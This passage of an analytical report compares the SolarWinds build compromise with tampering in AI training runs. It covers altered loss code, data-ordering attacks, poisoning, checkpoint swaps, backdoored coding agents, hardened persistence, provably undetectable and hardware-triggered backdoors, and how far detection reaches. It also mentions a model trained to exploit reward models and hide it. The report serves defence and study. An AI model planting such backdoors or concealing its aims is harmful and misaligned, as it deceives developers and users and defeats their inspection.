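The people who run a build platform are another risk, because they can often override its controls. Version 1.0 of SLSA gives the example of an attacker who uses an on-call engineer's access to build machines to change a build in progress. It calls for controls to prevent and detect such abuse, such as two-person approvals and audit logs, and advises customers to reject the platform's records unless they trust those controls. The working draft would also have platforms disable remote access to the build environment and, at the highest level of the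 new track, run builds inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that shields a computation from the machine's own operator.

SLSA's maintainers describe evading L3 as beyond the capabilities of most adversaries, but a foreign intelligence service with more than a year inside the network is not a typical adversary. Their entry on SolarWinds says only that higher build levels make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and to stay on the build platform.

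## How a training run can be altered while its reviewed code and data stay clean

SUNSPOT succeeded because the Orion build server compiled whatever source code was on its disk when the build ran. A training cluster has this weakness in more places. When a run starts, a scheduler copies the approved code, including the code that computes the loss, to the machines. A data loader reads examples from storage, shuffles them and passes them on in batches. If a machine fails, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint. An intruder who controls the machines could interfere at any of these points without changing the repository or the stored dataset.

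Researchers have tested most of these kinds of tampering, but they usually assumed a different attacker, such as someone who contributes bad code to an open-source project or publishes a bad model. Their experiments show what the tampering does to a model, but not how hard it would be to get into a company's cluster and stay there.

### A second goal in the loss

The closest match to SUNSPOT is an attack on the code that computes the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only this code and left the dataset, optimizer, settings and network architecture alone.

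For each batch, their code computes the usual loss, ℓ_main. It then copies the examples, adds a trigger to the copies, such as a small pattern of pixels, and labels them with the answer that the attacker wants. Running the network on the copies gives a second loss, ℓ_backdoor, which stays high until the network has learned to respond to the trigger. The code returns a weighted sum of the two in place of the ordinary loss:

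ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor

The optimizer lowers this total like any other loss, so the network learns both tasks. The altered examples exist only in the machine's memory and only while the step runs.

The difficulty lies in choosing α₀ and α₁. If α₁ is too small, the network never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network gets worse at its real job. The right values depend on the data and the model. Someone who runs the training can try several, but someone who only plants code has to get it right without seeing the outcome. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code work out the coefficients during training, with a method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It takes the gradient of each loss and looks for the coefficients, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

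minimize ‖α₀ ∇ℓ_main + α₁ ∇ℓ_backdoor‖²

Suppose a network has only two weights, with a main-task gradient of (2, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 1). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.4, 0.8), with coefficients α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by about the same amount, because the larger gradient gets the smaller coefficient.

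The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the settings, the code as it runs or the finished model. The attacker does need to know the task, the likely type of network and the general kind of data. (White pixels make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.)

The backdoors barely reduced the models' ordinary accuracy. An image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, reached 65.3 percent accuracy with or without the backdoor. The backdoored version labeled 99 percent of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an existing classifier, a trigger of one pixel worked equally well and lowered ordinary accuracy from 69.1 to 68.9 percent. A model for judging film reviews learned to rate 98 percent of reviews as positive if they contained the name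 of the director Ed Wood, so its trigger could turn up in text that the attacker had never touched. Harder tasks gave weaker results. A model that counted faces in photographs learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was switched off, but was right only 62 percent of the time.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that the malicious code would sit in the source code, where they say inspection could find it. An intruder on the training machines could avoid that inspection by swapping in an altered file as the run starts. Training programs usually load their code into memory once, so the altered version could keep running for weeks after the intruder restored the original. They did not test this attack, which requires the same kind of access that SUNSPOT had.

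| Point of comparison | SUNSPOT | Altered loss code |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One source file | The loss calculation |
| What the attacker must know | The exact version of that file | The task, the type of network and the kind of data |
| How it avoids a visible failure | Checks hashes and turns off compiler warnings | Balances the two losses automatically |
| How long it must act | Until the compiler has read the file | Over many training steps |
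| What it produces | The backdoor exactly as written | A learned behavior that worked 62 to 99 percent of the time |
| What could give it away | An altered file on disk during the build | Extra running time and memory |

The loss attack is less brittle than SUNSPOT, because its code adapts to the data and settings of each run. It is also easier to notice while it runs, because the second loss requires extra passes through the network, which take time and memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by starting the attack only when the network had nearly finished learning, or by altering half the examples in a tenth of the batches. They point out that operators can notice the slowdown only if they know how fast the run should be, which a company paying for a very large run has good reason to know.

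Ordinary software tests would have been little help in 2020. In the three popular training libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov checked, the tests confirmed that the loss had the right shape (a single number, for instance) but not that it had the right value. They proposed comparing the computational graph at every training step with a signed copy that an expert had approved. The graph is a map of the operations that lead from the input to the loss, so a second loss would show up as extra operations. This works if the attacker controls only the loss code, but an intruder with full control of the machine could disable the comparison, just as an intruder on the Orion server could have forged the list of source hashes.

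The experiments are six years old, and the only language model in them had 82 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) applies a related idea to newer language models. In this attack, the malicious code comes with a model that the victim downloads and fine-tunes. During fine-tuning, the code searches the victim's data for secrets and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. The attacker does not need to know the secrets in advance.

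### The order of the examples

A change to the data loader can affect a model even if every example is genuine. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when an attacker controls the order in which examples arrive. It lists several places where the attack code could hide, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the loader itself.

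Order matters because each step builds on the one before. Take two batches, and write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients they give at the starting weights θ₁. After both steps, leaving out smaller terms, the weights are:

θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂ g₁

H₂ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the two batches leaves the middle term unchanged but changes the last term from η² H₂ g₁ to η² H₁ g₂. The learning rate η is small, so one swap makes little difference, but an attacker who chooses the order of thousands of batches can make these differences add up.

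An attacker without access to the victim's model can choose an order by training a smaller model on the same batches and ranking the examples by their loss. Rearranging whole batches lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from about 90 percent to between 78 and 80, but had almost no effect on a model that classified news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did far more damage and lowered the image models' accuracy to chance. In another test, tampering during one epoch (a single pass through the data) left a model about 3 percent worse 90 epochs later.

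All of that is sabotage, and operators would probably notice it. The backdoor experiment used a subtler method. Shumailov and colleagues computed the gradient that a batch of images with a trigger would have produced. They then searched the clean images for a batch with nearly the same gradient:

minimize ‖∇L(triggered batch) − ∇L(clean batch)‖

The network updates its weights almost as if it had trained on images containing the trigger, although it is never given any. The search for suitable batches only sampled 300 candidates at random, but it worked for one trigger, a flag-like pattern. With that trigger, the model gave the attacker's answer 91 percent of the time when the attacker could read the model's weights, and at best 68 percent of the time when the attacker could not. The rate was more than 99 percent when the attacker put triggered images into the data instead.

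The method was unreliable. Success varied widely with the answer the attacker wanted, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points around the 91 percent figure and 19 around the 68 percent figure. A second trigger, made of white lines, succeeded only 34 percent of the time with access to the weights and 18 percent without, compared with about 10 percent by chance. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaced batches instead of only reordering the data, so some examples could appear several times and others never. Someone could therefore detect the attack by comparing a record of the examples used at each step with the intended shuffle. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

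"Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks" argues that data-ordering attacks get stronger with larger datasets, which offer more clean examples to choose from. That is plausible, but the paper's experiments used small benchmarks, and searching for matching gradients in a large language model would take much more computing time. It would be simpler for an intruder who controls the data loader to add examples.

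### A few hundred extra documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe data poisoning in percentages, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison. If an attacker needed 0.1 percent of the training data, a larger model would require more poisoned documents because it trains on more text.

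The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

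Training on 250 poisoned documents created the backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent.

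Souly and colleagues checked the pattern in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack. Putting the poisoned examples into fewer batches made them less effective, possibly because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

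In all these experiments the poison was part of the dataset, where a scan could in principle find it. A tampered loader could add the same documents in memory as it assembles the batches. The weights should change in the same way, because an update depends only on what is in the batch. The stored dataset would still have the right hash. So few documents would also be hard to notice in the loader's output. A check on the total amount of text would have to be accurate to about two parts in a million to detect them.

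Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but it would be of little use to a spy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test complex behaviors or whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that companies do before release. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

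### A different checkpoint

An intruder can leave the training program alone and replace the checkpoint, the saved model file it starts from. Companies usually train a language model in stages. After the initial training on large amounts of text, they use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good work. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Each later stage loads a checkpoint from storage, as does a run that restarts after a failure. If someone has replaced the checkpoint with one that contains a backdoor, the model will start the next stage with that backdoor even if the stage's code, data and settings are all clean.

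In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in a post, *Trained to betray*, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could get coding agents to run an attacker's code. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed experiment with this kind of attack, which three of the post's authors also worked on.

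The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks and added poisoned versions of some. In a poisoned version, the agent reads a trigger word, for example in a file name, and responds with a harmful command. Depending on the experiment, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands the user typed or opened the computer to remote control. Each poisoned example had a clean twin without the trigger, so that the model would learn to misbehave only when the trigger appeared. A short phase of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then restored some of the general ability the model had lost.

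Syros and colleagues tested the agents on five software projects unlike those in the training data. With roughly 600 poisoned examples, a quarter of the number of clean ones, the attacks succeeded in 33 to 63 percent of trials. With twice as many, they succeeded in 84 to 95 percent. The agents almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger. The team did not look for the smallest number that would work, but the results suggest that a useful backdoor in an agent takes more examples than one that makes a model produce gibberish.

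The next table shows how the attack that leaked the user's commands affected ordinary performance. TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified are tests of coding ability, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
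| 9 billion weights, clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. This holds for the smaller model, but for the larger one only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. A developer who compared the larger model's overall scores with the clean model's would have seen a seven-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

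The backdoor was also visible in the agent's reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned training examples included a sentence that acknowledged the trigger. When the team removed those sentences, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1 percent or less. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning at the right moment could therefore have caught the backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite newer work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so this way of detecting it may not keep working.

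The attacker in *Kerkoporta* publishes a model and waits for people to download it. Swapping a checkpoint inside a company would be harder, because the intruder would need a copy of the company's own checkpoint, enough computing power to train a backdoor into it, and a way to put it back before training continued past that point. The poisoned fine-tuning took a single GPU for models of 4 or 9 billion weights, but it would take a cluster for a frontier model, whose checkpoint might be several terabytes.

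Editing the weights directly would avoid most of this work. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent model a hidden backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). An intruder could therefore alter a model much faster this way than by training it. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits because the changed weights look abnormal. Further training might make these signs less clear, or it might weaken the backdoor.

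### Whether the backdoor works and lasts

The compiler translated SUNBURST exactly as the attackers had written it, and they could test the code on their own machines beforehand. Someone who tampers with a training run can only influence what the model learns, and cannot be sure that it will learn the intended behavior. The blind attacker never sees the result, and the data-ordering attacks sometimes failed for no obvious reason. A rehearsal is also harder to arrange than the trial release at SolarWinds was. To test a backdoor, an intruder would need either a second training run of similar size or confidence that results from a small model carry over to a large one.

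A training run can continue through a few strange batches, and its loss moves up and down anyway. An intruder can therefore get away with small mistakes, whereas SUNSPOT risked exposure if it broke the compilation.

Damage to the model's performance is a bigger risk, though the amount varies greatly between experiments. The blind backdoors lowered the performance of image and text classifiers by less than half a percentage point. The coding agents in *Kerkoporta* lost between five and seven points at first, but the backdoor may not be the main reason. Syros and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data alone lowers their performance by about five points.

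The worst loss of performance was in a study by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, in which they planted backdoors in three coding models. The largest model, with 30 billion weights, solved 101 of 300 test tasks before the backdoor was planted and 20 afterwards, a drop any developer would notice. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks beforehand, so their results can't show whether the backdoor did any damage.

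Zhan and colleagues mainly studied whether a backdoor survives further training on clean data. In their experiment, a comment in a program's code triggered the agent to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

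Before this training, the attack worked every time. Fine-tuning made it fail in most tests, and reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate after that. Zhan and colleagues then tried a version that the attacker had hardened in advance. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered tests in which the attack still worked, so differences of one or two points mean little.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
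|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The hardening follows from a short calculation. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger, and let G_b be its gradient. If G_c is the gradient of the developer's clean training, one clean update changes the backdoor loss roughly as follows:

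L_b(new weights) ≈ L_b(old weights) − η (G_b · G_c)

Clean training weakens the backdoor when the product G_b · G_c is negative, meaning the two gradients point in opposing directions, and strengthens it when the product is positive. In all three models the product was negative for the ordinary backdoor. The attacker's extra training made it slightly positive and also lowered the starting backdoor loss, so clean training had more to undo. For this, the attacker needed only examples of coding work similar to the developer's data, not the data itself. However, the formula describes a single small update, and even the hardened backdoors weakened over thousands of updates.

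The reinforcement learning probably had so little effect because its rewards depended on solving ordinary tasks. If the trigger never comes up, the reward doesn't discourage the response to it. Zhan and colleagues point to a similar result in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make a model safe. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the batches.

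These results cannot be carried over directly to a break-in. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the attacker supplied the starting model rather than swapping a checkpoint mid-run, and the developer's training was short compared with a large company's. Still, the results suggest that the timing of an intrusion matters a great deal. A backdoor planted early in the initial training would have to survive all later training, including the fine-tuning that removed most of the ordinary backdoors. One planted during the last stage would undergo little or no further training. Altered loss code has an advantage because it keeps training the backdoor into the model for as long as it runs. An intruder who kept access to the cluster could also replant the backdoor at each stage, much as SUNSPOT did with each build of Orion.

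## What can be learned by inspecting a finished checkpoint

### What the Orion library gave away

Once analysts suspected the Orion library, they could use a decompiler to turn it back into something close to source code, because programs built with Microsoft's .NET tools keep much of their structure and many of their names. Pearce describes the backdoor, SUNBURST, as only lightly obfuscated. One way it disguised itself was by storing hashes in place of telltale words. It hashed the names of the programs running on a victim's computer and compared them with a built-in list of hashes, so the names it was looking for did not appear in the file. Several security companies recovered those names by hashing likely ones until they found matches.

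SUNBURST would exit if it found any of more than a hundred listed programs running, including ILSpy, dnSpy and dotPeek, which can decompile the kind of library that contained it. But it could check for them only while Orion was running, so it couldn't prevent an analyst from decompiling the library without running it.

Analysts learned from the code what activated the backdoor and which security services it tried to disable. They also used the signature on an infected library and the empty classes in the trial release to help date the changes.

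### What a reader of weights has instead

A checkpoint contains long arrays of numbers, with labels that give each array's place in the network. The labels are usually the same in a clean model and a backdoored one. *Weight2Shell* (2026), a study by the security company CertiK, gives the dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model. For each token of text, the model passes a list of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer. Each layer has 13,824 neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the 5,120 numbers, applies a fixed function called SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. This product scales another 5,120 weights, which the layer then uses to update the list.

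One neuron therefore has 15,360 weights, and the neurons in one layer have about 212 million. No single weight has a meaning that an inspector could look up. An inspector can search the weights for statistical oddities, run the model and watch its neurons, or ask it questions and judge the answers. Each method has found some backdoors, but there are proofs that certain backdoors would escape all three.

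### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

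The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. Black-box undetectability holds against an inspector who can only send the model inputs and read its answers, while white-box undetectability also holds against one who can read all the weights.

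The black-box construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier and gives the attacker's answer. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The construction does not hide the circuit from someone who reads the weights, though that reader still couldn't activate it.

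The main white-box construction applies to a simple network that computes

answer(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest run draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a hidden regularity, so that for one secret vector k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle:

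cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

A cosine of 0.8 becomes about −0.8, so the whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer. The regularity appears only along the direction of k. Detecting it is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks that use another common function, the ReLU, but it assumes that a different problem is hard.

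In both white-box constructions, the attacker runs the approved algorithm on the approved data and tampers only with the random numbers. An accurate record of the run's code, data and settings would therefore not reveal the tampering. Nor would publishing the random numbers afterwards, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. Most training programs expand a short seed into the random numbers they need. A checker could regenerate the starting weights from that seed and expose a substitution, provided someone had fixed the seed before the attacker could choose it.

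### Which models the proofs cover

The 2022 white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose random features never change. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, and the proofs do not show that the hidden pattern would survive this. The cosine construction's backdoor is also undetectable but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

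Their own construction fixes this and extends to deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Again, the attacker changes only how the run generates the first layer's random numbers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing, and that advantage shrinks roughly with the square root of m/n. But this backdoor is narrower than the one in the bank example. It lets the attacker turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help get a forbidden input past a filter.

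*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to those in practical use. The attack starts from a finished image classifier, adds a faint pattern to some of its weights and covers the pattern with random noise. On CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor worked in at least 93 percent of cases, and ordinary accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than chance. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model given the same kind of noise, so it does not rule out that an inspector could notice the noise itself. A company that still had the original checkpoint could also compare the two files and see immediately that they differed.

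*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but its result holds only if the honest developer would also have obfuscated the model as a last step, scrambling its computation so that nobody can analyze it. Bogdanov and colleagues call the required technique far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks. Defenses that examined the weights failed in its experiments, but the paper states that it does not prove full white-box undetectability.

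| Work | What the attacker changes | Models covered | Who provably cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Any classifier | Anyone limited to queries |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers only | One hidden layer with fixed random features | Any efficient reader of the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers only | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Any reader, up to a small margin |
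| Choudhary and colleagues | The finished weights | Pre-trained image classifiers | Any efficient reader, if the clean model has added noise |

None of these proofs applies to a language model trained in the usual way. They do show that no detector can work for every kind of network, unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong.

### Why poisoned data is easier to uncover

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can hide through training data. It assumes the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples, which mark the inputs that should activate the backdoor. Suppose the attacker needs 1,000 labeled examples to teach a model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. The attacker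 therefore cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy secret rule, the trigger was a large number in one particular position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

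Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of example triggers, which a company usually lacks before an attack. In one experiment, the defender generated examples by searching the backdoored model for candidate triggers. This worked when the backdoor required up to eight secret strings to appear together, but usually failed when it required ten.

An intruder who only adds poisoned documents in the data loader probably faces the limit Kaneko describes. An intruder who controls the training machines can also tamper with other parts of the run, including the random numbers and the weights themselves, and the theorem covers neither. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Tampering with the run can therefore make the checkpoint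 harder to inspect than poisoning the dataset does.

### What inspectors have found in practice

The proofs concern the worst case, and real attackers may use cruder methods. Inspectors' success against those methods has depended largely on what they knew at the start.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for someone who has a language model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it causes. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 ways. It then looks for recurring strings in the output and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts. A piece scores as suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output less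 varied and changes it greatly.

In 12 backdoored versions of one small model, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective on models with up to 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms, but gives no rates. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft found that backdoors with more varied results, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct.

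Triggers that consist of a topic may also be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test was simpler than running the full scanner, but if the model rarely produces anything close to the trigger, the scanner's later steps have little text to analyze. An intruder who edited the weights directly would also leave no poisoned examples for the model to memorize.

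Partial triggers help an inspector only if they are close enough to the real trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a model trained to respond to a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standard) also responded to references to every other RFC. It did not respond to references to other bodies' standards written in the same form, so a test using citations in general could have missed the backdoor.

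Inspectors have less to examine when the backdoor is in an adapter, because the file contains only the changes to a base model. LoRA, the most common type of adapter, stores each change as the product of two small matrices. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a way to screen adapters without running the model or knowing the trigger. This method measures how strongly each change acts along its main directions and flags adapters with unusual patterns, such as most of the effect being concentrated in a few directions. The researchers evaluated it on 500 adapters. Inspectors have no comparable file for a model trained from scratch, because training produced all of its weights.

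Anthropic tested human investigators on a different problem in 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts that four teams who did not know this objective then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed despite extensive efforts.

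That is the best result for inspectors so far, but the conditions favored them. The model pursued its objective across many ordinary situations, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The training data also contained evidence of the objective, which an intruder who added examples only in memory would not have left.

### What changes when the trigger is known

An investigator may start with more information, for instance after an attack. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knew what the backdoor did but not what triggered it. The triggers were meaningful conditions, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. The researchers looked for internal changes that would make a model misbehave without the trigger, and tried to infer the trigger from those changes. The method recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic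 settings.

Inspecting a model for a backdoor is much easier when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German at a trigger the researchers had chosen. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and compared prompts with and without the trigger. Some features separated the two groups almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily cause the switch, but disabling certain others suppressed it. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave a recognizable mechanism inside a model, but the researchers found it using prompts that contained the trigger, which an outside inspector would not have.

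*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar difference in attempts to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by altering their internal activity. Changes based on six general questions worked no better than random ones. Changes based on the trigger worked better, but the researchers note that a user would not normally know the trigger.

### A backdoor that depends on the hardware

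All tests of a model's behavior assume that it will behave the same way after deployment. In November 2026 CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that breaks this assumption. When its researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent, using a model running on an Apple Mac, the agent opened Calculator. When they sent the same greeting to a model on an Nvidia A100 GPU, it only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

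The backdoor exploits a difference in arithmetic between the A100 and the Mac. The model stores numbers in a 16-bit format whose smallest normal positive value is 2⁻¹²⁶. The format can also represent smaller values, called subnormals. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹. When CertiK doubled 4,096 positive and negative numbers of that size, the A100 got every product right, while the Mac returned zero every time.

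The attacker uses this difference as a switch. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), a neuron can receive a value so small that it becomes zero on the Mac but stays nonzero on the GPU, so the neuron is active only on the GPU. CertiK first taught the model to request the command, then trained the switch to suppress the request on the GPU. The rest of the network has to amplify this tiny difference enough to change which token the model chooses. Weights that do this may look unusual to a scanner, but someone who tested the model only on an A100 would have had no reason to suspect it.

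Analysts could read SUNBURST's conditions in the decompiled code, but the condition in Weight2Shell is not written down anywhere, because it follows from how certain weights interact with a chip's rounding. CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run. A developer who serves one model on several kinds of hardware would have to repeat the tests on each, and testers would still have to find the right prompt.

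### How a checkpoint compares with a compiled library

A backdoor is harder to understand from a checkpoint than from a compiled library, especially before anyone has seen the backdoor work. Analysts could recover the conditions that triggered SUNBURST from the compiled file alone. Someone inspecting a checkpoint usually has to guess what the trigger might look like, and a scanner can search only for the kinds of traces its designers expected.

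Once an attack has revealed the trigger, investigators could try it on every checkpoint saved during the run and find the first one that responded. That would help them date the tampering, much as signatures and older releases did for Orion, provided the company had kept the checkpoints and the intruder had not altered them. They would still have nothing like Orion's decompiled class, which showed what else the backdoor could do.

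An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a compiled library by obfuscating the code or disguising the backdoor as an ordinary programming mistake. But most of a normal library is readable, so a heavily obfuscated section stands out and gives a reader grounds to reject the file. Malicious weights in a checkpoint don't stand out this way, because the benign weights are about as hard to interpret. Finding a backdoor is a good reason to reject a checkpoint, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the training run was not compromised.

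## Whether a training run can be repeated and compared

A scan of the weights can miss a backdoor, so a company might instead repeat the training run and compare the two results, as SolarWinds now does with its builds. This works only if two clean runs produce the same file. Ordinary training runs usually don't, although the causes are well understood and software can remove them, which can make training slower.

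### Why two clean runs give different weights

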